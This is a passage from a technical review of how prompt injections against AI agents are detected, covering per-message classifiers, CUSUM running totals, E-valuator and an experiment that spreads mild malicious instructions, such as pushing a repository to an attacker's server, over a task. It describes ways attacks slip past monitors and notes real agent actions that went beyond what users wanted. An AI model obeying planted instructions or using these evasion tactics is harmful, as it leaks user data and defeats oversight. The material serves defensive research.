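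Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a test collection covering 80 agents in eight subject areas, with about 400 tool outputs for each agent. Half of the outputs contained conflicting instructions, a quarter contained helpful ones, and a quarter contained none. They trained their classifier, AlignSentinel, on eight agents in each area and tested it on the other two. On average across areas, it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless outputs and missed 2% to 3% of hostile ones, depending on the underlying model. When trained on four subject areas and tested on the other four, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless outputs and missed at most 2% of hostile ones. It also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, a collection by other researchers.

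The detector identified hostile instructions better when helpful instructions had their own class than when it only separated hostile outputs from everything else. But the text-only classifier that Jia and colleagues trained on the same collection also did well, so the results do not show that a detector needs the user's request.

The push to an unfamiliar address would be a harder test. A line in the notes that gives a new address for the repository appears to serve the request to "push it", whoever wrote the line. The line is plausible and the detector can't verify it, as with the paired emails that make true and false claims of authority.

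### Checking each step against the user's goal

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a component that developers can add to their agents, describes checks on both tool calls and tool outputs. A language model receives the user's goal and the proposed call, and returns its confidence that the two don't match. By default, the system raises an alarm when that confidence reaches 0.7. If a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the check should stop the transfer. After a call has run, a similar check looks for data unrelated to the request, such as a bank balance in a weather report.

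OpenAI tested the component on 1,000 synthetic agent records, half of which contained a misaligned action. At a 1% false positive rate, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of the misaligned actions, and GPT-5 caught 99.8%. Both did far better than Liu's judges, but on an easier task. In OpenAI's example of an attack, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also requests a list of bank accounts. The check's instructions exempt related actions that help with the user's goal, so a push to the wrong server could well pass as a reasonable way to carry out "push it".

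The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate. It probably gave its highest confidence score to too many benign records, so no threshold could exclude them and still catch attacks. The checks also add delay, which builds up when an agent makes dozens of calls. A typical check took about 1.5 seconds with the default model and about 4 seconds with GPT-5.

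A judge's results also depend on the wording of its question. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge of indirect injections. Detection rates ranged from 11% with 1.4% false positives to 93% with 18.9% false positives. In the prompt with the highest detection rate, Fomin told the model to act as a security analyst, and the model flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Liu asked the Qwen judge about actions the user hadn't requested, and it caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu didn't try other wordings, so a broader question might have caught more, presumably with more false alarms.

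### Results from deployed systems

The companies that run large agents do not expect input screening to be enough. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble scams aimed at people. One email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring and told the reader's AI assistant that it had "full authorization" to send an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

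Anthropic publishes more numbers, but most of them measure how often attacks succeed against the whole product, which depends on the model's own resistance as well as any classifier. Comparing results with and without safeguards gives a rough idea of how much the classifier contributes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, attacks on its browser extension succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improvements covered both the classifiers and what happens after they flag something. Repeated attempts are harder to withstand. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's technical documentation for Opus 4.6, reports that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against an agent operating a graphical interface 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

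Later models resist so many attacks on their own that these comparisons show little about classifiers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's documentation gives an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a 2026 test commissioned by Anthropic, all 720 attempts against each of three models failed with auto mode on. Without any safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the classifiers had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model.

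Anthropic gives error rates for the classifier that checks commands in Claude Code, though it isn't strictly a per-message classifier because it also sees the user's messages and earlier tool calls. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and a slower second stage, which rechecks only what the first flagged, reduced this to 0.4%. Together, the two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, including pushes to untrusted repositories, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. None of these figures is a detection rate for prompt injection, and Anthropic's descriptions of auto mode give no separate rate for the probe that scans tool outputs.

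In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

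More context about the project helped the classifier catch attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it has unsaved changes, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The system now also checks before a push whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

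## Adding up weak evidence over time: the method and its arithmetic

A per-message classifier ignores every score below its threshold, so an attacker can try to get past it by dividing an attack into small steps. In an example from *Amplify, Don't Create*, a coding agent receives three separate pieces of text: a request to push its work to an extra address when it finishes, a later text that supplies the address, and a request to include a settings file of the kind that often holds passwords. Each might score a little higher than ordinary text without setting off an alarm. A monitor that adds up these small differences could catch such an attack, but only if the detector produces them.

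### A running total that resets at zero

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is the standard way to keep such a total. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, where a small but lasting change in a product's measurements can mean that a machine needs adjusting. The formula is

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

Here sₜ is the score of event t, and k is the reference level, a typical score for a benign event. The total is gₜ₋₁ before the event and gₜ after it. It starts at 0, and the "max" sets it to 0 whenever it would otherwise be negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a level h, which is separate from the threshold for single scores.

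*Amplify, Don't Create* uses the median benign score as k. It distinguishes a trajectory's peak, its highest single score, from its persistence, the highest value the total reaches. In the examples below, k is 0.43 and the single-event threshold is 0.50.

| Scores in order | Total after each event | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47, 0.43, 0.47, 0.43, 0.47, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.08, 0.08, 0.12, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.16 |
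| 0.47, 0.41, 0.41, 0.47, 0.41, 0.41, 0.47, 0.41, 0.41, 0.47 | 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0.04, 0.02, 0, 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each 0.47 adds 0.04 and each 0.43 adds nothing, so the total reaches 0.16 although no single score reaches 0.50. With h at 0.10, the monitor would raise an alarm at the third 0.47.

The middle row also contains four events at 0.47, but each 0.41 subtracts 0.02, so two of them cancel one 0.47, and the total keeps returning to zero and never passes 0.04. If the four 0.47s had arrived together, the total would have reached 0.16. An attacker can therefore keep the total low by doing ordinary work between the steps. In the bottom row, every score is below the reference level, so more such events would never raise the total.

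Resetting the total stops earlier benign events from offsetting evidence of a later attack. Without the reset, 20 benign events scoring 0.41 each would bring the total to −0.40, and it would then take ten attack events scoring 0.47 each to return it to zero.

If k were 0.40, ordinary events scoring 0.43 would add 0.03 each, and a harmless task with 20 of them would reach 0.60, so the monitor would mostly detect long tasks. If k were 0.46, the four events in the top row would add only 0.01 each. Setting k at the median is a compromise, but about half of all benign events score above it, so a chance run of them can raise the total. Factories usually set k somewhat above the normal value so that ordinary variation tends to lower the total.

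### How much evidence a score contains

A difference of 0.04 may mean a lot from one detector and nothing from another. If the operator knows how often each score occurs in attacks, P(s), and in benign use, Q(s), a better quantity to add is the logarithm of their ratio. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives this version of CUSUM as

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + ln(P(sₜ) / Q(sₜ)))

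A score that is twice as common in attacks as in benign use adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the total, and one that is twice as common in benign use subtracts the same amount. The formula uses logarithms because the probabilities of independent scores multiply, so their logarithms add.

Let D be the average number of nats that an attack event adds, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and let γ be the average number of benign events between false alarms. The average number of attack events before an alarm is then roughly

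delay ≈ ln γ / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the number of events the monitor needs to collect the ln γ nats required for an alarm, at an average of D nats per event. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM achieves this delay when γ is large and that no other rule can improve on it in the worst case.

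For one false alarm per 1,000 events, ln γ is 6.9. Detection then takes about 14 events if each supplies 0.5 nats of evidence, and about 690 if each supplies 0.01. If attack and benign scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.5 nats corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 for single events, and 0.01 nats to 0.54.

This formula is accurate for very large γ but overstates the delay when γ is modest and the evidence is weak. With bell-shaped scores, statisticians also use the approximations

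γ ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D and delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / D

where h is the alarm level in nats. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that expressions of this kind become exact as attack scores approach benign ones. They give delays of about 10 and 170 events instead of 14 and 690.

The trajectories in one run of *Amplify, Don't Create* had 7 to 24 events. A detector that gets 0.5 nats per event could catch many attacks that start early in tasks of that length. At 0.01 nats, even the shorter estimate is seven times the length of the longest task. One false alarm per 1,000 events is also a fairly loose limit, about one for every 50 tasks of 20 events. Tightening it to one per 10,000 would add ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the budget, which would take four or five more events at 0.5 nats each.

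All these delays apply only if every event after the attack starts is part of it. Suppose each later event has a one-in-four chance of being an attack step, and the monitor can't tell which ones are. With bell-shaped scores, the average information falls from 0.5 nats per event to about 0.04, and the delay rises from about 10 events to roughly 70, so a fourfold drop in the share of attack steps makes the delay about seven times as long.

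The formulas also assume that scores are independent. An agent asked to review ten pages about prompt injection may read ten passages that each score 0.47, and CUSUM would count them as ten pieces of evidence even though they share one harmless cause. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that interactions with language models are inherently dependent, because earlier answers and tool outputs affect later prompts. Xie suggests looking for changes in how each score depends on what came before. A monitor might then give the first high score full weight and the next nine much less, but it would need enough benign records to learn how scores normally depend on earlier events.

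### When no rule over the scores can work

Some attacks produce every possible record of scores as often as benign trajectories do, and adding up the scores can't detect them. A record here is a trajectory's complete sequence of scores, including their number and order. As with the rows in the earlier table of pushes, flagging a record adds its share of attacks to the detection rate and its share of benign trajectories to the false-positive rate. If a rule flags the record only some of the time, both amounts shrink by the same fraction. When the two shares are equal for every record, the two rates are therefore equal under any rule that uses only the scores, whether it is CUSUM or a neural network. For example, a rule that flags 1% of benign trajectories catches 1% of these attacks.

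The proof requires whole records, not just single scores, to have the same distribution in attacks and benign use. Suppose a detector outputs only 0.47 or 0.41, each half the time in both cases, so its AUROC for single events is 0.5. Suppose also that benign scores are independent of each other, while in an attack the first score repeats throughout. Among trajectories with ten events, a rule that flags ten equal scores then catches every attack and flags only about 0.2% of benign trajectories (2 in 1,024).

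CUSUM would do worse here. With k at 0.44, ten scores of 0.47 add up to 0.30, but ten scores of 0.41 leave the total at zero, so it would miss half the attacks. The sequence of scores may therefore still contain information when the CUSUM result is weak, in a pattern other than a lasting rise.

### A running total for jailbreaks

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a CUSUM monitor for jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to produce content it should refuse. Many jailbreaks work gradually, through a series of messages that each seem harmless.

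Before each of the model's replies, SafeDream reads the model's internal activations and condenses them into 69 numbers. A small network converts these numbers into a risk r between 0 and 1, and SafeDream takes its log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)). It subtracts the average log-odds of benign conversations and adds the difference to a running total that can't fall below zero. For instance, if the benign average is −1, a turn with a risk of 0.5, which has log-odds of 0, adds 1 to the total.

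When the total comes close to the alarm level, SafeDream uses a second network to simulate the next three turns. It runs eight simulations with user messages from known attacks and eight with user messages from benign conversations. If the total rises much further in the attack simulations than in the benign ones, SafeDream raises an alarm early.

Yan and colleagues tested this on about 30,000 attack conversations, which averaged five turns, and on benign conversations that GPT-4o wrote on the same topics. SafeDream detected 88.7% of the attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model complied, and flagged 7.9% of the benign conversations. Without CUSUM, it detected 93.8% of the attacks and raised its alarms earlier, but it flagged 13.8% of the benign conversations. CUSUM therefore reduced both correct and false alarms. Raising the threshold for single turns would also have reduced both,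 and the comparison doesn't show that adding up scores was better.

Some evidence suggests that the order of the turns mattered. SafeDream's sequence model had an AUROC of 0.908 with the turns in order and 0.633 with them shuffled. A network that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, close to chance. But shuffling also lowered that network's AUROC, to 0.410, which shouldn't happen if it ignored order. Other classifiers that judged one turn at a time scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on the same conversations, so single turns did contain some information.

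Yan and colleagues justify using CUSUM by citing George Moustakides's 1986 proof that it is optimal. That proof applies to independent observations, but SafeDream computes each risk score from the whole conversation so far. One suspicious message can therefore raise several later scores, and the total may count it more than once.

The same design could monitor an agent, with tool outputs and tool calls in place of conversation turns, if the operator has access to the model's activations. Injections would probably be harder to detect than jailbreaks, though. A jailbreaker reads each reply and asks for a little more, which tends to produce a steady rise in risk. Someone who plants three sentences in three files usually gets no replies and doesn't control what the agent reads between them. A successful jailbreak also ends in visibly harmful text, which Yan and colleagues labeled using classifiers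 that read each reply alone. A push to an attacker's server may look harmless even after it has happened.

### Limiting false alarms over a whole task

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and γ only determines how often. An operator may prefer a guarantee about whole tasks, for example that at most 1% of benign tasks will ever set off an alarm, regardless of their length. A fixed false-positive rate per event can't provide this because every extra event is another chance for a false alarm.

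Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, offer a method with such a guarantee, which they built to spot tasks that an agent is going to get wrong. Another model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after each step. E-valuator then computes the ratio

M = (probability of the scores so far if the task fails) / (their probability if it succeeds)

To estimate M, the method trains a simple classifier for each step to predict failure from all the scores so far, then divides the predicted odds of failure by the usual odds. If 20% of tasks fail, the usual odds are 1 to 4. If the classifier predicts a 50% chance of failure, the predicted odds are 1 to 1, so M is 4. Because each classifier uses all the scores so far, the method doesn't need to assume that they are independent.

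In tasks that succeed, M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value after the next step always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A threshold of 100 therefore limits false alarms to 1% of successful tasks, even if the operator checks after every step. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same theorem to tool-using agents, with checks after each retrieval or tool call.

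The theorem requires the true value of M, but E-valuator has only an estimate. It therefore calculates its threshold from a separate group of successful tasks, using the highest value that M reached in each. This restores the guarantee with high probability, but with the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues recommend, a 1% limit requires at least 765 successful tasks. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

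The E-valuator paper reports tests on six collections of mathematics problems and factual questions. On one of them, HotpotQA, with a 40% limit on false alarms, E-valuator caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A threshold on the verifier's scores, set from the same kind of data, caught 36% with a rate of 12%. E-valuator may have caught more partly because it came closer to the false-alarm limit. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, it ended failing tasks after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. An injection detector would need a far lower limit on false alarms.

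*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests E-valuator on data closer to injection, including harmful text and conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies. It compares E-valuator with a simple rule that doesn't add up scores but raises an alarm at the first one past a fixed threshold, set so that few benign sequences ever cross it. The simple rule caught about as many unsafe sequences overall and raised its alarms earlier, though E-valuator caught more in the testers' conversations and the simple rule caught more of the harmful text. On mathematics problems, a version of E-valuator that relies directly on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit in some settings, presumably because its estimate of M was inaccurate.

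The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a verifier trained to check mathematics with the model's own confidence in its words, at a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong answers caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. All the rules did much worse with the weaker scores.

An operator could use E-valuator against injection by replacing successful tasks with benign ones and failures with attacks. The limit on false alarms would then hold whatever the attacker does, because it depends only on benign data. New benign tasks would still have to resemble the old ones, and a new tool or a model update could make them differ. The detection rate would not be guaranteed in the same way, because E-valuator learns from examples what the scores look like during an attack, and a new attack may produce a different pattern.

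### Attackers who know about the monitor

Lorden's formula assumes that the attack's scores have a fixed distribution. Ramtin and colleagues show that an attacker who knows γ and chooses how closely to imitate benign scores can make the delay grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. For example, if γ is 1,000 and the attacker leaves 0.001 nats of evidence per event, the approximations above give a delay of about 460 events. An attacker who leaves 1/γ nats per event can expect to go undetected for almost half the average wait for a false alarm, whatever γ the operator chooses.

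Ramtin and colleagues assume that an attacker who stays this close to normal does less damage per step. That may hold for someone who floods a network with traffic, but it is doubtful for prompt injection, where one ordinary-looking push can leak everything.

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that no trial period can rule out an attacker who leaves the agent alone until the trial ends, which is a reason to keep monitoring afterward. In an experiment with AgentDojo's banking tasks, agents that had passed such a trial committed 96 security violations in 192 tasks once the attack began, and none in 191 comparable tasks without the attack.

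Singh's monitor therefore continues after the trial. After each task, it records whether a violation occurred and compares the count with a reference rate p₀, the highest rate expected without an attack. A simple version tests for one assumed attack rate. If p₀ is 22.5% and the assumed rate is 88%, each violation adds 1.36 nats and each clean task subtracts 1.87. An attacker who causes violations in half the tasks lowers the total by 0.25 per task on average, so the monitor may never raise an alarm. Violations beyond what p₀ allows can then grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The CUSUM example had the same weakness, with scores of 0.41 cancelling the 0.47s.

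To fix this, Singh averages the likelihood ratios for many possible attack rates between p₀ and 1, so that one of them is always close to the attacker's real rate. The agent shuts down permanently when the average reaches 1/α. The chance of shutting down an unattacked agent is then at most α, and over H tasks (at least eight) the excess violations can't exceed

√(½ H (ln(H/α) + c)) + 1, where c = (1 − p₀) / (4p₀)

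The limit holds for any strategy, even if the attacker can read the monitor's current total. It grows roughly with the square root of H, so four times as many tasks allow a little over twice as many excess violations. With 100 tasks, p₀ at 22.5% and α at 5%, the limit is 21.6 excess violations. Singh calculated that the best attacker would average 13.7, compared with 35.2 against the simple version.

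Singh also tested the monitor on 48 runs of 24 banking tasks each, against an attacker that knew the rule and saw the total. Violations fell from 12.00 per run without a monitor to 4.71 with the simple version and 3.81 with the averaged one. Neither version raised a false alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Much of the reduction came from shutting agents down, which cut the average number of completed tasks per run from 24 to about 12. But violations per completed task also fell, from 50% to about 31%.

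Several violations per run would be too many if one leaked password can do lasting harm. An attacker can also exploit a reference rate that is too high. If p₀ is 5% and the true benign rate is 1%, the attacker can cause four extra violations per 100 tasks indefinitely without exceeding p₀.

The monitor also needs a trusted record of which tasks ended in a violation. AgentDojo provides one by checking the simulated bank against the attacker's goal after each task, but a deployed agent usually has no comparable check. If the operator counts a detector's alarms instead, Singh's theorem bounds the number of alarms rather than harmful actions, and a malicious push that scores like a benign one is not counted.

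## An experiment on injections spread thinly over a task

CUSUM can only add up differences that a detector's scores already contain, so its value depends on how a real detector scores an attack spread over a task. In *Amplify, Don't Create*, J Alex Corll tested this by inserting several mild malicious instructions into each record of an agent doing ordinary work and measuring how far the running total rose. In code repository tasks, the total tended to rise more for malicious insertions than for harmless ones, but this result is based on only four attack trajectories. In tasks with files and downloads, the malicious insertions didn't raise the total at all.

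### Writing attacks without access to the detector

Corll finalised the detector before the experiment and did not change it afterwards. It scores each event with two classifiers and keeps the higher score. One classifier works on short strings of characters. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes a classifier of this kind, which breaks a text into overlapping strings of three to five characters. The word "push", for example, yields "pus", "ush" and "push". It adds up a learned weight for each string it recognises and converts the sum into a score. It caught 96% of the injections in that paper's test, but it can mistake a text that discusses an attack for a real one. The detector's other classifier converts a passage into a list of 384 numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and compares the list with those of known attacks.

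Corll set the alarm threshold for a single event at 0.50 by trying different thresholds on about 50 trajectories. The scores of attack and benign events overlapped heavily in those trajectories.

The experiment took its ordinary tasks from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 20 tasks each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. The GitHub tasks take 6.3 steps on average, nearly twice as many as tasks in AgentDojo.

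An automated loop wrote the insertions. It revised each one until a judge based on the open language model Qwen3-30B scored it below the threshold, up to a limit of six revisions. The loop had no access to the detector. With access, it could have kept revising until the detector missed every insertion, and the misses would have shown only that the loop worked.

An insertion can also score low because it contains no instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex therefore checked that each insertion had a specific instruction tied to an action in the record, such as a push. Corll added the insertions to records of ordinary tasks and doesn't report how often an agent would obey them.

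Corll put the same number of harmless insertions into other trajectories, which served as controls. The main measure was the change in persistence, which is a trajectory's persistence with the insertions minus its persistence without them. If the total peaked at 0.10 without the insertions and 0.15 with them, the change is 0.05.

This subtraction matters because the trajectories with enough repository actions to hold four insertions were not typical. Before Corll inserted anything, those chosen for attacks already tended to score higher than the controls, with an AUROC of 0.750 for persistence and 0.778 for peak. In a comparison of final scores, this existing difference would have looked like an effect of the insertions.

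### A first test on concentrated attacks

Corll first ran the detector on nine existing attacks and 40 benign trajectories. Six of the attacks were handwritten, and three came from a collection of conversations in which people tried to manipulate a model over several messages.

| What the AUROC ranks | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single events (33 attack, 83 benign) | 0.766 |
| Trajectories, by share of events at or above the threshold | 0.657 |
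| Trajectories, by peak | 0.828 |
| Trajectories, by persistence | 0.858 |

Corll concludes that accumulation works better than scoring single events, because persistence leads by 0.092. Corll estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling the trajectories 2,000 times and recalculating the lead each time. The 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 0.155, which excludes zero.

But adding up scores doesn't explain most of this lead. A trajectory's peak, its highest event score, reaches the threshold exactly when a per-message classifier would flag at least one of its events, so ranking trajectories by peak already measures how well a single-event alarm detects attacks. The single-event figure is lower partly because it counts every low-scoring event in an attack as something to catch. If an attack has one event at 0.9 and three at 0.4, the three low scores reduce the event-level AUROC, even though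 the one high score is enough to raise the alarm.

The fair test of accumulation is therefore to compare persistence with peak. The difference is 0.031, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.100, so the true difference could easily be zero. Corll calls the two statistically tied and says the design makes this expected, since each of these attacks contains an event that stands out by itself.

Differences in length may have helped both measures. The attack trajectories had 3.7 events on average and the benign ones 2.1, and a longer trajectory has more chances to produce a high score. If every score were a random draw from the same distribution, a trajectory with four events would have a higher peak than one with two about two thirds of the time.

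Accumulation's lead over single events also depends on the detector. It was 0.137 with an older, weaker version of the similarity classifier. Improving that classifier raised the AUROC for single events from 0.677 to 0.766, so accumulation added less. Persistence was only slightly ahead of peak with either version.

### Four insertions in a repository task

The main experiment used attacks that no single event reveals. They resemble the push to an attacker's server, but the malicious text is spread over four insertions at different points in the task. Corll attempted 24 insertions in six trajectories. One insertion scored 0.523, above the alarm threshold, so its trajectory no longer counted as a spread-out attack. Another trajectory failed the check for real instructions. That left four attack trajectories from three tasks, and six controls.

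| Attack trajectory | Change in persistence | Controls with a smaller change in persistence | Change in peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0513 | 4 of 6 | 0.0513 |
| B | 0.0329 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| C | 0.1432 | 6 of 6 | 0.0113 |
| D | 0.0082 | 3 of 6 | 0 |

The attack had the larger change in persistence in 17 of the 24 attack-control pairs, for an AUROC of 0.708. For the change in peak, the count was 10 of 24, with ties counted as half, for an AUROC of 0.417. Corll takes this difference as evidence that the insertions worked by adding up. If each attack had contained one conspicuous insertion, the peaks should also have separated attacks from controls.

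Trajectory C is the best evidence for this. The reference level was 0.4295, so an insertion below the threshold of 0.50 could add at most 0.0705. Two insertions could add at most 0.141, so at least three of the four must have contributed to the rise of 0.1432. Trajectory A is much weaker evidence because its persistence and its peak rose by the same amount, as they would if a single insertion had caused the entire rise. Without trajectory C, the attacks would score higher in 11 of 18 pairs, an AUROC of 0.61.

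Harmless text also raised the total. Two of the controls rose by 0.0597 and 0.0545, and both increases were larger than those of three of the four attacks. Chance alone could have produced the overall result. Of the 210 possible ways to assign the "attack" and "control" labels to the ten trajectories, 37 (about 18%) would have the "attacks" score higher in at least 17 pairs. Corll gives no interval for the AUROC, saying it would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and presents the figure as a description of these ten trajectories.

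### Files and downloads

Corll then repeated the procedure with actions on files, downloads and paths, and added shopping tasks. Three of the six attack trajectories failed the check for real instructions. In the other three, the insertions didn't change persistence, while persistence in the median control rose by 0.0235. The AUROC was 0.167, or 3 of 18 pairs.

The detector failed because it gave almost every action on this set a score near 0.42. The malicious insertions scored about 0.39 to 0.43 and the harmless ones about 0.42 to 0.45, with the reference level at 0.4285. Some routine requests for information about a repository scored higher than the attackers' download instructions. The Qwen judge had rated the same malicious insertions as somewhat suspicious, but this detector, which is of a different kind, did not.

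The three rejected attack trajectories raised persistence more than the three accepted ones. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance, but it would make sense if the detector responds to alarming wording rather than to instructions that an agent could carry out.

Corll tried reference levels from 0.25 to 0.50 and found none at which the malicious insertions added more than the harmless ones. At 0.25, the trajectories' total persistence did separate attacks from controls, with an AUROC of 0.889, but at a level that low the monitor mostly detects long GitHub tasks rather than attacks.

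Corll concludes that accumulation amplifies an existing margin but cannot create one, which follows from the arithmetic of this form of CUSUM. The experiment adds a case in which a working detector had no margin on fairly ordinary malicious instructions.

The attack scores on this set were slightly lower than the benign scores, though Corll also calls the two indistinguishable. A rule that added up unusually low scores would therefore probably have ranked these trajectories better. But there is no reason to expect the same pattern in other tasks, and such a rule would raise alarms over any long stretch of bland text.

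An earlier and larger test supports the same conclusion. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) presents a formula for scoring conversations. Each message gets a score from fixed text patterns. The conversation's score is its highest message score, plus 0.45 times the share of messages that match any pattern, plus bonuses for signs such as several kinds of suspicious phrase or repeated retries. A score of 0.7 or more blocks the conversation. A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, although no single message scores 0.7 or more.

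This formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign ones. But Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories the patterns were written to find, so most of their malicious messages had a margin from the start. On two other collections, in which the attackers used innocuous language, both the formula and a weighted average of the same scores caught nothing.

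### The range of scores that can help

Accumulating scores can improve on an ordinary alarm only through events that score between the reference level and the alarm threshold, since lower ones add nothing and higher ones set off the alarm by themselves. Corll puts this band at roughly 0.45 to 0.50, since the reference level varied from about 0.43 to 0.45 across runs. With a reference level of 0.45, four events in the band could add at most 0.20 in total.

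Runs before the main experiment show that detection depends heavily on the band in which the insertions score. In one run, with nine attack and six benign trajectories and a reference level of 0.451, the insertions scored between 0.41 and 0.46. Persistence had an AUROC of 0.463 and peak had 0.454, both close to chance. In another run, the insertions scored between 0.47 and 0.49, and persistence reached an AUROC of 0.75. A quarter of the insertions in the repository experiment's four surviving attacks scored between 0.46 and 0.50, while none did in the file and download experiment.

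These numbers describe one detector and are weak evidence about attacks in general. The band is narrow because this detector gives ordinary text a score of about 0.43, not far below its threshold. An operator could rescale the scores so that typical benign events scored 0.1, which would make the band much wider without adding information. The band's width matters less than whether attack events fall in it more often than benign ones do.

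An operator can use the band to check the detector. If known attacks score no higher than ordinary work, adjusting the running total won't help, and the detector needs better training or more context. The remedy may differ by kind of action, as it would have here.

### Twelve runs of three tasks

The result is based on four trajectories, and AgentDyn has few suitable tasks for collecting more. Only four of its GitHub tasks suit an attack that steals a repository, and only three of those contain enough actions for four insertions. Running four models on each of the three tasks would produce 12 trajectories, but Corll argues that these would not be 12 independent results, because all runs of one task have the same structure, similar scores before any insertion, and the same places where malicious instructions can go.

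Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives a simple example, in which a researcher takes two rats from a population whose average on some measure is 50 and measures each rat ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2 for the population average, which excludes the true value. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the average really is 50, is 0.00000027. Using one average per rat, the p-value is 0.287. By taking more measurements, the researcher would learn more about those two rats but nothing about the rest of the population.

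*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent results a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 12 runs, four per task, a ρ of 0.5 gives 4.8 effective results and a ρ of 0.8 gives 3.5. If all the runs of each task come out the same, ρ is 1 and the 12 runs give three effective results. Corll doesn't estimate ρ for these tasks.

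The correction can be large in AI testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), grouping the results by benchmark multiplied some standard errors by up to 2.9. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, rechecked their own security test of tool-using agents and found that its 10,200 recorded runs came from 180 distinct requests, based on 15 situations. The models ran without randomness, so the repeats were exact copies.

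Corll considered a test that treats each task as one result and compares three task averages with six controls. If the insertions make no difference, the attacks are equally likely to be any of the 84 possible sets of three values from the nine. Even if all three attacks ranked above all six controls, the p-value would be 1/84, or 0.0119. Extra runs on the same three tasks could not lower that limit, because they would only make each task's average more precise.

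A p-value of 0.0119 would still pass the usual standard of 0.05, but the attacks would have to win at least 16 of the 18 pairs to meet that standard. Winning 16 gives a p-value of 4/84, or 0.048. Corll projected an AUROC of about 0.78 for the larger experiment, which corresponds to winning 14 of 18 pairs and a p-value of about 0.13.

A check planned in advance gave another reason to stop. The attack trajectories proposed for the larger experiment should have scored about the same as their controls before any insertions, with an AUROC for persistence between 0.45 and 0.55. The AUROC was 0.292, meaning the controls already scored higher.

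### How much weight the study can bear

Trajectory C shows that several insertions, each too mild to raise an alarm, can together clearly raise a real detector's running total. The study can't show how often that would happen. It has one author, and its results all come from one detector and one judge of whether the instructions were real. A detector such as Horizon-Labs, which did far better than most in Liu's test, might give the file and download attacks a margin that this one missed. Corll leaves that question to a separate study, to avoid adjusting the detector until the results improve.

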